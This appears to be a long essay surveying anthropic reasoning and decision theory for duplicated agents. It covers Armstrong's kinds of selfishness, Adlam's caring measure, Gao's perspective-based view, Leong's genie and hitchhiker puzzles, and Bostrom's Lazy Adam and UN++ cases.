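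Armstrong also describes the psychologically selfish agent, who is indifferent to her copy, as halfway between a total utilitarian and an agent who is her copy's enemy. Each enemy values the other's loss as much as her own gain, so after tails the gains cancel and buying is worth 0 to them. Buying is worth $2-2x$ to a total utilitarian after tails. The mean of these two values is $1-x$, which is what buying is worth to the psychologically selfish agent.

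The presumptuous philosopher needed a fuller description because the right odds for him depend on how he is selfish. If he is psychologically selfish, even odds are right. If he is physically selfish and each of the trillion trillion possible philosophers had the same small chance of being the only one in the small universe, he should accept the enormous odds.

Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would want to. For instance, someone about to be copied would want her successors to care about each other, so that whichever of them found the million-dollar button would press it.

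An online post, *where do selfish values come from*, uses this instability to explain how each human comes to care most about himself, given that no brain contains a description of its owner at birth. It proposes that people are selfish because they are not updateless. A commenter objected that an agent could consistently care about one particular individual in every possible world. The author replied that this was not the kind of selfishness that needed explaining. A person who cares about whoever he turns out to be has different aims before and after he finds out, which was also the difficulty in Room 1.

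### A measure of caring

The philosopher Emily Adlam reaches a related conclusion without relying on Armstrong's principles. In *Against Self-Location*, she distinguishes superficially self-locating uncertainty from pure self-locating uncertainty. If you wake without a clock, your uncertainty about the time is only superficially self-locating, because your body woke at a particular time for biological reasons and an observer could estimate that time as well as you could. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure, because he and Dup both exist for certain and no physical process decided which of them "he" would be. Adlam argues that practical rationality can't tell us what credences to have in pure cases.

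Suppose that copy $i$ wins $v_i$ and that the copies aim to maximise

$$G=\sum_i c_i v_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the importance they give to copy $i$'s winnings. The best strategy for them all to follow is the one that would suit a single person with a credence of $c_i/\sum_j c_j$ in being copy $i$. In the experiment with five copies of different sizes, equal weights give equal credences, and weights proportional to mass make the heaviest copy the "likeliest". The credences contain no information that was not already in the weights.

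Adlam contrasts this with ordinary gambling. If you want to win as much as possible by betting on a die, you still have to find out how often it lands on six, whereas with copies you have nothing left to find out once you have chosen the weights. Repeating the experiment to see which credences did best for one person over time would not help either. If we could follow the same person from one run to the next, she would have a history that identified her, and her uncertainty would no longer be pure.

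Adlam borrows the term "caring measure" from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who used it for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The agent has to supply this measure, because the problem doesn't determine it. Adlam allows one restriction, that the weights must not be negative, since copies with negative weights would accept bets that all of them were certain to lose. Otherwise agents may weight their copies however they like. For example, you might reasonably give no weight to Boltzmann brains, because they vanish before they can benefit from winning a bet. You would then always bet that you are not one, however many of them share your experiences.

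This freedom is narrower than the one Armstrong allows. Adlam thinks there may be a rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to whole worlds, and her argument concerns only how to divide each world's share among the people in it. She suggests in a footnote that her view supports the "double halfer", who keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads both on waking and after hearing that it is Monday. In the ticket problem both copies gain the same amount after tails, so a copy pays 50 cents however she divides the tails half of her credence. Armstrong's total utilitarian pays more because her weights add up to two after tails and only one after heads. Even if Adlam is right that nothing compels us to care equally about the people within a world, it doesn't follow that we are free to give more weight to worlds with more people.

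Treating every such credence as a form of caring also has a problem. Dr. Evil could decide that he cares nothing for Dup. On Adlam's account, he may then act as though he were certain not to be Dup, and refuse to surrender. But if he is Dup, the Force will still torture him, and he will suffer just as much. Deciding which duplicates matter to him doesn't remove his reason to fear for himself. Adlam can reply that no choice of weights protects whoever is Dup, and that there is no physical fact beyond the existence of both men for Dr. Evil's credence to match. Those who share Dr. Evil's fear will probably feel that this reply leaves out the fact they care about most.

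### What a self-interested copy should do

Suppose the ticket costs 60 cents. A physically selfish copy buys it and a psychologically selfish copy refuses. Both have judged the coin and done the arithmetic correctly, and each cares only about people she regards as herself. They disagree about which possible people's losses are their own, so neither can decide whether to buy just from the advice to look after her own interests.

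Armstrong thinks we should infer a useful notion of who an agent is from what she cares about, rather than infer what she should care about from a theory of personal identity. An example of the second inference is that if Beauty's survival consists in the survival of her body, perhaps she should be physically selfish. On Armstrong's approach, someone who would happily step into a machine that destroyed her body and built an exact replica elsewhere already has something like the psychological view, while someone who would refuse has reason to doubt it. The theory of identity then describes agents' preferences, so it can't be used to correct them.

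Defenders can say that this view preserves the everyday notion of selfishness. That notion covers how to value lives that continue in a single line, and both agents agree completely about those. "Selfishness" was never defined for duplicates, so it isn't surprising that it can be extended to them in more than one way, just as "my property" could be if houses could divide.

This explains well why the instruction is ambiguous, but it gives little help to the person who has to decide. Expected utility theory usually takes preferences as given, which is harmless when she knows what she wants, and here she seems to. She wants to be richer, which is why she asks whether to buy the ticket. Under the theory, the answer depends on how she values a world in which somebody exactly like her exists and she does not. She may never have had a preference about that, and she may doubt that her question was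 about it, since she wanted a dollar for herself, not the best total or average across several people.

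## The view that no average over copies measures one's own interest

In *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Xianda Gao (2018) argues that a person who has been copied is not a random draw from the group of copies. Totals and averages describe the group, but she is asking about one person, whom she identifies simply as "me". Gao concludes that there is no such thing as the probability that she is the original, and so no weighting of the copies' payoffs measures her own interest.

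### Two ways of picking oneself out

Gao imagines waking alone in an empty room. A message on the wall says that aliens have made a trillion clones of a certain human, and that you are one of them. In one sense you obviously know which one is you, because you can point to yourself and say "this is me". You could do so even if you didn't know the other clones existed. But you can't describe yourself in a way that would let an outsider find you. If you hold up six fingers, another clone may be doing the same.

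Gao calls these first-person and third-person reasoning. In third-person reasoning, the clones are on a par and form a class, told apart only by features such as room numbers. In first-person reasoning, everybody else is part of your surroundings, so there is no such class. Self-interest is also first-person. Your own pain matters most to you because you feel it, whereas a room number gives an outsider no reason to favour one clone over another.

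Someone who asks "What is the probability that I am the clone in room 7?" refers to herself in the first person and then asks for her place in a third-person list. Gao thinks this question has no answer, just as "Why am I not Bill Gates?" has none. In his view, SSA and SIA are both wrong to treat "I" as a random draw, whichever kind of draw they use.

On this view, a coin toss that decides how many clones exist still has a probability. Suppose the aliens put clones in 1,000 rooms if the coin lands heads, but only in the first ten if it lands tails. You wake up, and later learn that you are in room 7. SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 when you wake and about 99 percent once you learn your room number. SIA gives heads about 99 percent when you wake and 1/2 once you learn the number. Gao stays at 1/2 throughout. He reasons that you learn nothing about the coin from waking, since you could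 never have found yourself not existing, and nothing from the room number, since an outsider already knew that somebody would be in room 7. The same reasoning makes him a double halfer about Sleeping Beauty.

Like any double halfer, he can therefore price the ticket that pays a dollar on tails at 50 cents without assigning a probability to being one copy rather than the other. He runs into difficulty when copies in the same world would receive different amounts.

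### Repeating the copying

Gao returned to the subject in *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name dadadarren. In the post's thought experiment, an alien splits you down the middle during the night and completes each half with an accurate clone of the missing one. Two people wake up with your memories, L with your original left side and R with your original right side. The question is how probable it is that you are L.

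Most people would say 1/2. Gao asks what would happen if you went through this every night and counted the mornings on which you turned out to be L. He sees no reason for the proportion to approach 1/2 or any other number, because no process decides which of the two people you are. An outsider who picked one of the two at random each morning would get L about half the time, but that frequency would come from her picking. (In Sleeping Beauty, the 2018 paper keeps the repetitions within one memory by fitting ever shorter experiments into the time before the next dose of the drug.)

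One can reply by counting people. After ten nights there are 1,024, of whom one remembers being L every time and 252 remember being L exactly five times. As the nights go on, a growing share of the people will have been L about half the time. Finney drew his family tree in 1997 for much the same purpose. But you can expect to be in this majority only if you treat yourself as a random pick from all the people, and Gao rejects that assumption.

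The commenter benjamincosman asked whether the argument would also rule out ordinary probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a coin marked L and R, hides it in a box in front of you, and puts a coin showing the opposite side in front of Bob. Over a hundred tosses, you could also guess L every time and always be wrong. Gao answered that the frequency of a fair coin approaches 1/2 for you in particular, and that a long run of one side would be a freak event. But someone who has been L every night can't call this unlikely, because it is who she is.

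This reply is partly circular. Nothing forces a fair coin to land heads half the time. We expect it to because we already consider long sequences with other proportions of heads improbable. So the repetition argument can't show by itself that being L has no probability. It depends on the claim that a coin toss is a random process and that becoming L or R is not.

Many physicists and philosophers would question that contrast for quantum coins. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur in different branches, so tossing the coin is a kind of copying. The probability of heads then reflects uncertainty about which branch one is in. Gao accepts that his view conflicts with this interpretation.

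### Where ordinary probability begins

Gao accepts first-person probabilities when a random process acts on people who already exist. Suppose ten people sit in a dark room, and someone puts a white hat on one of them at random and black hats on the rest. Your chance of having the white hat is 10 percent, and would be the same if the other nine were mannequins. If an incubator creates 100 people and then assigns them to 100 rooms at random, you have a 1 percent chance of being in room 53. But if it creates one person directly in each room, Gao says there is no probability that you are in room 53.

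To find where the difference lies, benjamincosman described intermediate cases in which the incubator randomly generates a description of each person, such as a genome. It might create each person in a room as soon as their description is ready, or finish all the descriptions first. It might shuffle the descriptions before creating anyone, or create everyone in a waiting area and then shuffle them into rooms. Gao accepted a probability when people are shuffled after they exist, and rejected one when there is no shuffling. When only the descriptions are shuffled, he thought it depends on whether you can identify yourself with a description before you exist, and he saw no solid answer to that question.

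The distinction oddly makes your confidence in the 1,000-room case depend on how the aliens place the clones. If they create all the clones first and then assign rooms at random, your chance of getting room 7 is 1 in 1,000 after heads and 1 in 10 after tails, so on learning that you are in room 7 you should become about 99 percent confident of tails. If they create each clone in its room, you should stay at 1/2. A clone who slept through the procedure would have to know which one the aliens followed before she could bet on the coin, although both end with identical people in the same rooms.

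### A forced bet

Someone who refuses to give a probability may still have to act. In benjamincosman's first game, the alien has split you once, and you receive $1,000 for correctly saying "I am L" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not L". In another game it has split you twice, producing LL, LR, RL and RR, and the question is whether you are LR.

| Answer | Payoff if you are LR | Payoff if you are not LR | Total for the four copies |
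|---|---|---|---|
| "I am LR" | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| "I am not LR" | 0 | $999 | $2,997 |

He would say "I am L" when there are two copies, because half of 1,000 is more than half of 999, and "I am not LR" when there are four, because a quarter of 1,000 is less than three quarters of 999. He called these fractions probabilities, and suspected that anyone who made the same choices but refused to call them that was only arguing about definitions.

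Gao didn't make the same choices. He would say "I am L" and "I am LR", simply because always giving the positive answer saves effort, and he asked why this would be wrong. He granted that the four copies would have more money between them if they all denied being LR, but argued that aiming for this means benefiting people similar to oneself at the expense of whoever offers the bet. He suggested that people adopt this aim because of feelings that evolution has favoured, and that it is especially attractive here because no strategy maximises one's own money. benjamincosman conceded that people could adopt another objective without noticing when the original one can't be met.

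One could argue for "I am not LR" without adding up anyone's money. Suppose the four-copy game takes place ten times, with each person's winnings copied along with her. Of the million or so people at the end, about 92 percent would be richer if they had always said "I am not LR" than if they had always said "I am LR". So a copy who always says "I am not LR" usually ends up richer. Gao objects to such figures because "usually" still refers to a proportion of the copies. Another commenter, xepo, asked what one should tell the clone who has made the recommended guess hundreds of times and always lost. She may lose again next time, and we know that some clone will.

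This is a fair point about the unlucky clone, but it is harder to accept when the numbers are more extreme. Suppose a machine makes 999,999 duplicates of you, and all million people must choose between two drinks. One makes only the original violently ill, and the other makes only the duplicates ill. If Gao is right, a selfish person has no more reason to choose the first drink than the second. Gao can explain the usual preference for the first as a wish that fewer people should suffer. But someone holding the glass would probably be afraid for herself, and would think the numbers gave her a reason to be.

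benjamincosman's last example has a machine in front of each of the two copies. L's machine pays $1,000 for pressing "I am L", and R's pays $999 for pressing "I am not L". The machines look the same. Just before the copies choose, the experimenter announces that he will toss a coin and swap the machines if it lands heads. It lands tails, so everything stays where it was. Gao agreed that this toss makes a difference. Without it, there is no correct button. With it, a random process has determined which machine you face, so you should press "I am L" for an expected $500 instead of $499.50.

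It seems strange that a toss which moves nothing could create a correct answer. But if Gao is right about that toss, a copy can also help herself by tossing her own coin. If she lets it choose her answer in the four-copy game, she expects $500 if she is LR and $499.50 if she isn't. She can work this out without a probability of being LR, but she still can't say whether tossing is better than denying that she is LR, which would pay $999 if she isn't and nothing if she is.

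On Gao's view, an agent can still choose by self-interest when one act is at least as good as the alternatives for every person she might be. A commenter asked whether to go to the gym if ten Boltzmann brains appear for every real person like you. Gao replied that there is no probability of being one of them, but that a Boltzmann brain is about to vanish and loses nothing by deciding to exercise, so you can decide as though you were real. In the Dr. Evil case, surrendering is better for the agent if he is Dup and worse if he is Dr. Evil, so self-interest doesn't determine whether he should surrender.

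### One player's choice and everybody's

In *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (January 2024), Gao applied the distinction to Psy-Kosh's version of the green-room dilemma, which involves no copies. Twenty players draw balls from an urn, and a bet goes ahead only if everyone with a green ball agrees. All the players share the result equally. Before the draw, agreeing is worth −$1 to each player. But a player who draws green becomes 90 percent confident that the urn is mostly green, and agreeing then seems worth 28 cents to that player.

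Gao accepts both calculations. He calls the plan to refuse a coordination strategy, meaning a single instruction for everybody, which an outsider could have written. An outsider learns nothing from hearing that somebody drew green, so the plan should use a probability of 1/2. A personal strategy is what one player should do for her own benefit, taking the others' answers as given, and it should use 9/10. If she expects the others to refuse, her answer makes no difference. If she expects them all to accept, she should accept too, but she would wrongly refuse if she used 1/2.

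On this account, the paradox appears when someone works out the 9/10 for one player and then treats her answer as everyone's. Radford Neal had already argued, in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, that the inconsistency goes away if we don't assume that people in the same situation all act alike. Gao thinks they may well act alike, but argues that even this wouldn't turn one player's decision into a plan for the group. They might all accept because each correctly expects the others to, and then lose an average of a dollar each per game. He considers this a failure to coordinate rather than an inconsistency.

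The two calculations in the urn game differ in how many people's answers a player takes herself to be choosing. The fault therefore isn't quite a confusion between one person's payoff and the group's, since each player receives a twentieth of the total and whatever raises her share raises everybody's. To make one player's payoff differ from the group's as well, Gao suggests dividing the total among only the players with red balls. A player with a green ball then has nothing at stake, but a group that plays often would still want her to refuse.

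One commenter asked where the outsider's perspective comes from, since the players make all the decisions. Gao answered that the players adopt it by committing to coordinate. Ape in the coat, whose earlier treatment of the dilemma the post criticises, thought ordinary conditional probability was enough. The probability that the urn is mostly green is 9/10 given that *I* see green and 1/2 given that *somebody* does, and which one to use depends on the bet. A player who sees green could therefore bet ten dollars of her own at even odds on the mostly green urn, for an expected gain of $8, and still refuse the group's bet. Gao objected that this amounts to picking whichever probability avoids a bad result.

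But the two agree on what the player should believe, because she got the ball by a random draw. So one can accept Gao's diagnosis of the urn game and still hold that a copy has a 1/2 chance of being L.

### Which later person is me

The commenter avturchin asked Gao, as an objection, whether you can plan at all if you can't say which future person you will be. Gao replied that everyone who will remember being the present you counts as your future self, and that there is no probability of any one of them being the real one. On Gao's view, you should do what is best for them when an act affects them all in the same way, but there is no rational way to be selfish when their interests conflict. *"Which Future Mind is Me?" Is a Question of Values*, an August 2024 post by dadadarren, makes the choice among successors depend on what one cares about, much as Armstrong does.

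The button cases differ under these replies. In the case with the million dollars, a machine picks at random which of the two copies finds the button. Once both exist, each has a 1/2 chance of being picked, so before looking around her room she can value a policy of pressing at $499,995. In Christiano's smaller case, copy A loses $1 and copy B gains $2. If "A" means the original and "B" the duplicate, neither can say that she expects to gain 50 cents unless someone first assigns the letters at random. So for Gao's selfish copy, a plan made before she knows her position has a definite value only if chance, rather than the copying itself, determines who will pay.

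## Choices that change who is counted

In most of the cases so far, chance fixes how many copies face a decision, and their choices affect only what they receive. Chris Leong asked what happens when the choice itself determines who faces it. The total and the pooled average can then rank acts differently, because the expected number of counted agents depends on the act. A copy who counts only the people in her present situation has a more basic problem, because her choice may change who those people are.

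Leong thinks almost every decision has this feature. Over a long enough future, small acts have large effects, and someone may one day run simulations of people in your position, so the number of agents who can't tell themselves apart from you will usually depend on what you do. In Leong's puzzles this effect is large and predictable, but for most decisions you couldn't say which act would lead to more of these agents, so it is hard to see how the effect should influence you.

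### Two genies and a driver

In Evil Genie, a genie who predicts perfectly lets you choose between getting a million dollars and being pelted with rotten eggs. If he predicts that you will take the money, he also creates many clones of you, who face what looks like the same choice. They ask for the money too, and he tortures them instead of paying.

You will regret either choice as soon as you make it if you care only about yourself. If you ask for the eggs, the genie has made no clones, so you must be the original, who could have had a million dollars. If you ask for the money, you are almost certainly a clone and should expect torture.

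The opposite happens in Leong's imperfect version of Parfit's Hitchhiker. In the original problem, you are stranded in a desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he believes you will pay him $50 when you get there. Once in town, you have no selfish reason to pay. In Leong's version, the driver always recognises an honest promise, but 1 percent of the time he picks people up whether or not they intend to pay. Passengers learn a week later whether they were in that 1 percent.

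If you refuse to pay, you immediately know you are in the 1 percent, since nobody else who refuses reaches town. The driver would have rescued you anyway, so you are glad you kept the $50. If you pay, you think you had only a 1 percent chance of reaching town otherwise, so you are glad you paid, though one payer in a hundred will feel differently a week later. To keep a sense of fairness from deciding the matter, Leong suggests a driver who rescues your whole family and demands the execution of a random half of them. You would want to outwit that driver if you could.

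In the Dilution Genie thought experiment, you can have $10 or $1,000,001. If the genie predicts that you will choose the larger sum, he creates 999,999 clones, who make the same choice but receive only $1 each. The million people who then exist receive $2 on average, so $10 may be the better choice. But if you take the $10, you know that you are the original and could have had $1,000,001.

These reactions have a common source. Once you have chosen, you are one of the people your choice has put in your position, and you judge both options by how those people would have fared.

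| Puzzle | What you chose | Who is then in your position | What would be best for them on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil Genie | Eggs | The original | Money |
| Evil Genie | Money | The original and the clones | Eggs |
| Imperfect Hitchhiker | Refusing | The 1 percent | Refusing |
| Imperfect Hitchhiker | Paying | All the hitchhikers | Paying |
| Dilution Genie | $10 | The original | $1,000,001 |
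| Dilution Genie | $1,000,001 | The original and the clones | $1,000,001 |

(The table gives zero to a clone under an option that would have left him uncreated, and to a hitchhiker who dies in the desert.)

The two regrets in Evil Genie don't contradict each other, because they compare the same two options for different populations. Both regrets are also odd. You now wish you had asked for the money because you know you are the original, but if you had asked for it, you would not have known that. A clone facing torture can't wish that he had been pelted with eggs instead, because if everyone had asked for eggs, he would never have existed.

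### Three ways to fix the average

A rule for choosing has to say which group matters before anyone chooses. Let $S(a)$ be the set of agents who find themselves in your situation if you choose $a$. Leong considers three rules:

- Individual averages: score each option $a$ by the mean payoff of the agents in $S(a)$.
- Pairwise averages: to compare $a$ with $b$, average the payoffs of both options over everyone in $S(a)$ or $S(b)$.
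- Overall averages: average the payoffs of every option over all the agents who would be in your situation under at least one available option.

The pairwise and overall rules give a payoff of zero to anyone who doesn't exist under the option in question.

Suppose the imperfect Hitchhiker involves a hundred hitchhikers, one of whom the driver would rescue even if he refused to pay. Each values his life at a million dollars, and death counts as zero. If they all pay, a hundred people reach town, each with a payoff of $999,950. If they all refuse, one person reaches town, with a payoff of $1,000,000. Individual averages count only the people who reach town, so they favour refusing. The other two rules count all hundred under both options, which lowers the average for refusing to $10,000, so they favour paying.

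| Puzzle | Individual averages | Pairwise and overall averages |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect Hitchhiker | Refuse | Pay |
| Evil Genie | Eggs | Eggs |
| Dilution Genie | $10 | $1,000,001 |

The pairwise rule divides the group's total under each option by the same number of people, so it ranks the two options by those totals. In Dilution Genie, the group has a million members, who receive $2,000,000 between them under one option and $10 under the other. The individual rule divides the first total by a million and the second by one, which gives $2 and $10.

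### When an option leaves nobody to count

Individual averages fit the view that only the people in your present situation count. But if the driver is a perfect predictor, nobody who would refuse to pay reaches town, so the set $S(\text{refuse})$ is empty and the average over it is undefined.

One could score an empty set as zero. If we measure payoffs as gains or losses in town, paying then scores −$50 and refusing scores zero. Refusing therefore ranks higher, and people who follow the rule die in the desert.

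One could instead rule out any option that leaves nobody to count, which rules out refusing to pay the driver. Leong rejects this remedy because of a case he calls Retro Blackmail, in which a blackmailer with perfect foresight makes a demand only if he foresees that you will pay. Nobody who would refuse receives a demand, so the remedy rules out refusing here too. You would then pay, even though the blackmailer would have left you alone if you had been disposed to refuse. Pairwise and overall averages count you under both options, so they give the sensible answers of paying the driver and refusing the blackmailer.

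It is also unclear what refusing in town means if nobody who would refuse can get there. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong proposes feeding the observations that successful hitchhikers make in town into the decision procedure of someone who never gets there, and treating the output as what he would have chosen. This explains what the driver is predicting, but it doesn't give us an individual average for refusing, since there is still nobody who refuses in town whose payoff we could average.

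Leong also finds it counterintuitive that the rule may count someone under one option and ignore him under another, even though he exists either way. For example, the 99 hitchhikers who die under refusal drop out of the average because they are dead, which makes the survivor's score look better.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Pairwise averages handle all the two-option puzzles, but they can fail with three options. Leong shows this with seven clones, none of whom knows which one he is. A perfect predictor works out whether person 1 would choose option A, B or C in town, then wakes some of the clones in town and the rest on a plain. The clones on the plain receive payoffs that depend on what they would have chosen in town.

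In Leong's example, any two options between them put six of the seven clones in town. B beats A by an average of 2/6 to 1/6, C beats B by 1/6 to 0, and A beats C by 1/6 to 0. Whichever option the clones choose, another would have been better by the rule.

Three agents are enough to produce a circle. All three exist whatever happens, but the prediction determines which one of them faces the choice.

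| Option | Who faces the choice | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To compare A with B, we count agents 1 and 2. Their average is 1/2 under A and zero under B, so A beats B. To compare B with C, we count agents 2 and 3, and B beats C by 1/2 to zero. To compare C with A, we count agents 3 and 1, and C beats A by 1/2 to zero.

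Each comparison leaves out the one agent who would gain from the losing option. When we compare A with B, for instance, we ignore agent 3, who gets B's only payoff. If we count all three agents throughout, every option averages 1/3 and the circle disappears.

Someone with these preferences is easy to exploit. If she holds B, she will pay a cent to exchange it for A, another cent to exchange A for C, and another to exchange C for B. She then has B again and is three cents poorer. One could use the pairwise rule only for choices between two options, where it can't produce a cycle. But the presence of a third option doesn't explain why the people who mattered in each comparison should stop mattering.

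### An option nobody would take

Ranking options by their overall averages can't produce a cycle, because it uses the same group for every option. Its weakness is that the group depends on which options are available. Leong's Catastrophe Button has three clones. Under options A and B, persons 1 and 2 are in town and person 3 wakes on the plain. If A and B are the only options, we average over persons 1 and 2, who get an average of 3 under A and 4 under B, so B is better.

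Now there is also an option C, a button that causes an unimaginably bad outcome. Nobody would press it, but if somebody did, person 3 would wake in town as well, so the overall rule has to count him. He gets nothing under A and loses about a thousand under B, so the averages become 2 for A and −333 for B. Leong calls it absurd that the rule now favours A when the only change is a button that nobody would press.

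A commenter replied that the original comparison should have counted person 3, who was left out merely because he would see a plain instead of a town. All three clones exist whatever happens, and B would hurt one of them badly, so an updateless agent who cares about all of them will choose A with or without the button. The commenter advised against letting the reference class depend on observations.

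This works well if person 3 is your exact clone and you accept the updateless view. But an agent who cares only about herself will ask why she should include him. When only A and B are available, she can see that she is in town and he isn't.

### Semi-clones

Leong presses this objection by replacing the clones with what he calls semi-clones. A semi-clone makes the same choice as you in the problem at hand but may have grown up in another country, have a different personality and like different flavours of ice cream. You might feel some concern for an exact clone, but you have much less reason to feel it for a stranger who happens to make decisions the way you do. Leong adds that your semi-clones might have teamed up to murder your family.

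In an earlier version of the Catastrophe Button, from the same discussion, one option turns strangers into copies of you. A hundred people are in separate rooms, and only the choice made in room 1 matters. You see that your room is red. Under options A and B, only room 1 is red, and the other 99 people are semi-clones with memories unlike yours. Under option C, every room is red and everyone has your memories.

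| Option | Room 1 | Each of the other 99 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −10 | −890 |
| B | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| C | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100,000 |

If C isn't available, you know from seeing red that you are in room 1, and if you are selfish you will choose A. If C is available, you count all hundred people under the overall rule, and you should choose B.

The commenter answered that the agent has to specify how much it cares about each person. B is better if the agent cares equally about all hundred people, however unlike it they are, and A is better if it doesn't care about the semi-clones. Whether C is available doesn't matter in either case. With these payoffs, A is better as long as the agent gives each semi-clone less than about 5 percent of the weight it gives itself, since 50/990 is about 0.05.

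This removes the effect of the irrelevant option, but it lets the group you count depend on your choice, because you now care about the other 99 people only if C has given them your memories. Leong pointed out that Evil Genie then becomes a problem again. Suppose asking for the money creates semi-clones who can't tell that they aren't you. If you ask for eggs, you know that you are the original, and you can't take comfort in having spared people you care about. If you ask for the money, you are probably one of the semi-clones.

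### Ten sleepers

In reply, the commenter showed that such a dilemma can arise without clones, predictors or lost memories. Ten selfish people go to sleep. An experimenter wakes one at random and offers him two buttons. If he presses button 1, he gets a mild electric shock and the experiment ends. If he presses button 2, he gets a candy bar, and the experimenter wakes the other nine in separate rooms and offers each the same buttons. For them, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Everyone knows these rules in advance, but nobody who wakes knows whether he was woken first.

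Let a shock be worth −1 and a candy bar +1.

| Policy | First person | Each of the other nine | Average over those who wake to choose | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone presses 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Everyone presses 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Button 2 is better if we average over the people who wake to choose, but button 1 is better if we average over all ten. The payoffs are the same in both columns, but if everyone presses button 1, only one person faces the choice, and the first average leaves out the nine who slept through and went home unharmed. Before going to sleep, each of the ten would prefer the policy of pressing button 1, because it gives him a 10 percent chance of a shock and a 90 percent chance of nothing.

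The commenter thought this policy was probably right, but conceded that following it is uncomfortable. If everyone else presses button 1, a person who wakes must be the first, because otherwise the experiment would already have ended. He can press button 2 and get a candy bar instead of a shock. The others would then wake, press button 1 and get nothing, so his defection wouldn't hurt them.

The commenter compared this to betraying a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If all the players have the same goal, the best shared policy is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one player would help them all. If the players are selfish, the best shared policy may not be an equilibrium, and in this case it isn't.

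Pressing button 2 isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone else presses it, a sleeper expects −0.8 before the experiment if they plan to press it too, but −0.1 if they plan to press button 1.

The sleepers can improve on both policies by randomising. If each presses button 2 with probability $q$, each expects

$$\frac{1}{10}(2q-1)-\frac{9}{10}q^2.$$

The first term is his expected payoff from being first. The second is the chance that he is one of the other nine and that both he and the first person press button 2. The value is highest at $q=1/9$, where it is about −0.089, slightly better than −0.1. But even under this plan, a selfish sleeper could raise his own expected payoff to zero by always pressing button 2.

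Leong doubted that the example could work without semi-clones. You can infer that you are first only if you are sure that the others would press button 1. Ten strangers might press different buttons, so if you press button 1, you can't be certain that only you faced the choice. If the others are semi-clones, you can infer from your own choice what they would do, and the dilemma is as strong as in Evil Genie.

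This case makes it hard to defend averaging only over those who face the choice. The nine sleepers are real people, and each took part in the experiment knowing that he might be woken first. Sparing them the choice shouldn't lower a policy's score.

### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

The puzzles above concern whose payoffs to average, but under SSA with the widest class of observers, a choice that changes the population can also affect credences. Eve's confidence that she won't become pregnant is an example. Bostrom extends her story to cases where the couple seem to control unrelated events.

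In Lazy Adam, the couple can produce a child whenever they like. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose that the chance of a deer is 1 in 10,000 and that a child would lead to a population of two billion. If no deer comes, Adam and Eve will have been the first two of two billion people, which has a probability of one in a billion under SSA. The odds in favour of the deer are therefore

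$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}:\left(\frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}\right),$$

or about 100,000 to 1. Adam can put his feet up and wait.

In another version, Adam has already shuffled a deck of cards, and Eve resolves to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. She can then be almost certain that it is. The couple's resolutions seem to have moved a deer in the earlier version and changed the past in this one.

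Bostrom argues that SSA implies nothing so strange. If Adam had made the resolution, he would have had good reason to expect the deer, but almost certainly no deer would have come. An outside observer who knew the same facts but was not in the reference class would still give the deer a chance of 1 in 10,000. To judge what would have happened, we imagine a world with the same laws as ours and as similar as possible up to that morning, and in such a world people's plans don't affect whether a deer appears.

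Adam can follow this argument but can't use it, because it relies on our knowledge that many people came after him. If Adam knew that we would exist, he would know that he was going to have a child. So if he had resolved not to have one if a deer appeared, he would also know that no deer would appear. As things are, his resolution is evidence that the deer will appear but doesn't cause it to, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain.

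The rule misleads Adam badly, which may still seem a serious fault. Bostrom replies that probabilistic reasoning always misleads some people in unusual positions, and that the first two humans were in a very unusual one. If 90 prisoners are in blue cells and ten in red ones, and all of them bet that their own cell is blue, ten will lose, but that doesn't make it a bad bet. Adam's descendants, however, never have to decide whether to wait for this deer, so the rule misleads everyone who uses it for that decision.

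The advice is hard to test by repeating the story. If ten thousand such gardens existed side by side, about one Adam would get his deer. But under SSA, each Adam's credence that he will get one would stay close to 1 in 10,000, because whether a particular couple had a child would barely affect a total population of some twenty trillion. So Adam's confidence in the original story depends on there being no other gardens, which is hard to connect with whether a deer will appear.

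SIA gives Adam no such confidence, because the extra weight it gives to larger populations cancels the improbability of being so early in one. But it gives a similarly odd result if the additional people are exact copies of Adam. Suppose he arranges for a billion copies of himself to wake if the deer comes, and to wake alone if it doesn't. Beforehand, his credence that the deer will come is 1 in 10,000. After waking, his odds that it came are again about 100,000 to 1 in favour. He can predict this change, and 9,999 times out of 10,000 the deer won't come and he will wake alone, wrongly confident that it did.

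Whether Adam should act on his credence depends on his decision theory. Bostrom discusses this with an example set in 2100, when a stable and all-powerful world government called UN++ expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each of which has a 90 percent chance of occurring and would damage human settlements. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived by a large factor. Under SSA, the government should then become confident that the bursts won't happen.

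An evidential decision theorist will recommend the plan if the bursts are bad enough, because adopting it is good news about them. A causal decision theorist will reject it if she thinks population policy can't affect distant stars. But a theory of causation might count a long series of such coincidences as a causal link. The government would then have reason to adopt the plan if it expects to adopt it, and reason not to if it expects not to.

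Like Leong's hitchhiker, who approves of whatever he has done, this government has two self-supporting choices. The hitchhiker approves because his choice affects who is left to judge it, whereas the government approves because of what it infers about the world from its decision.

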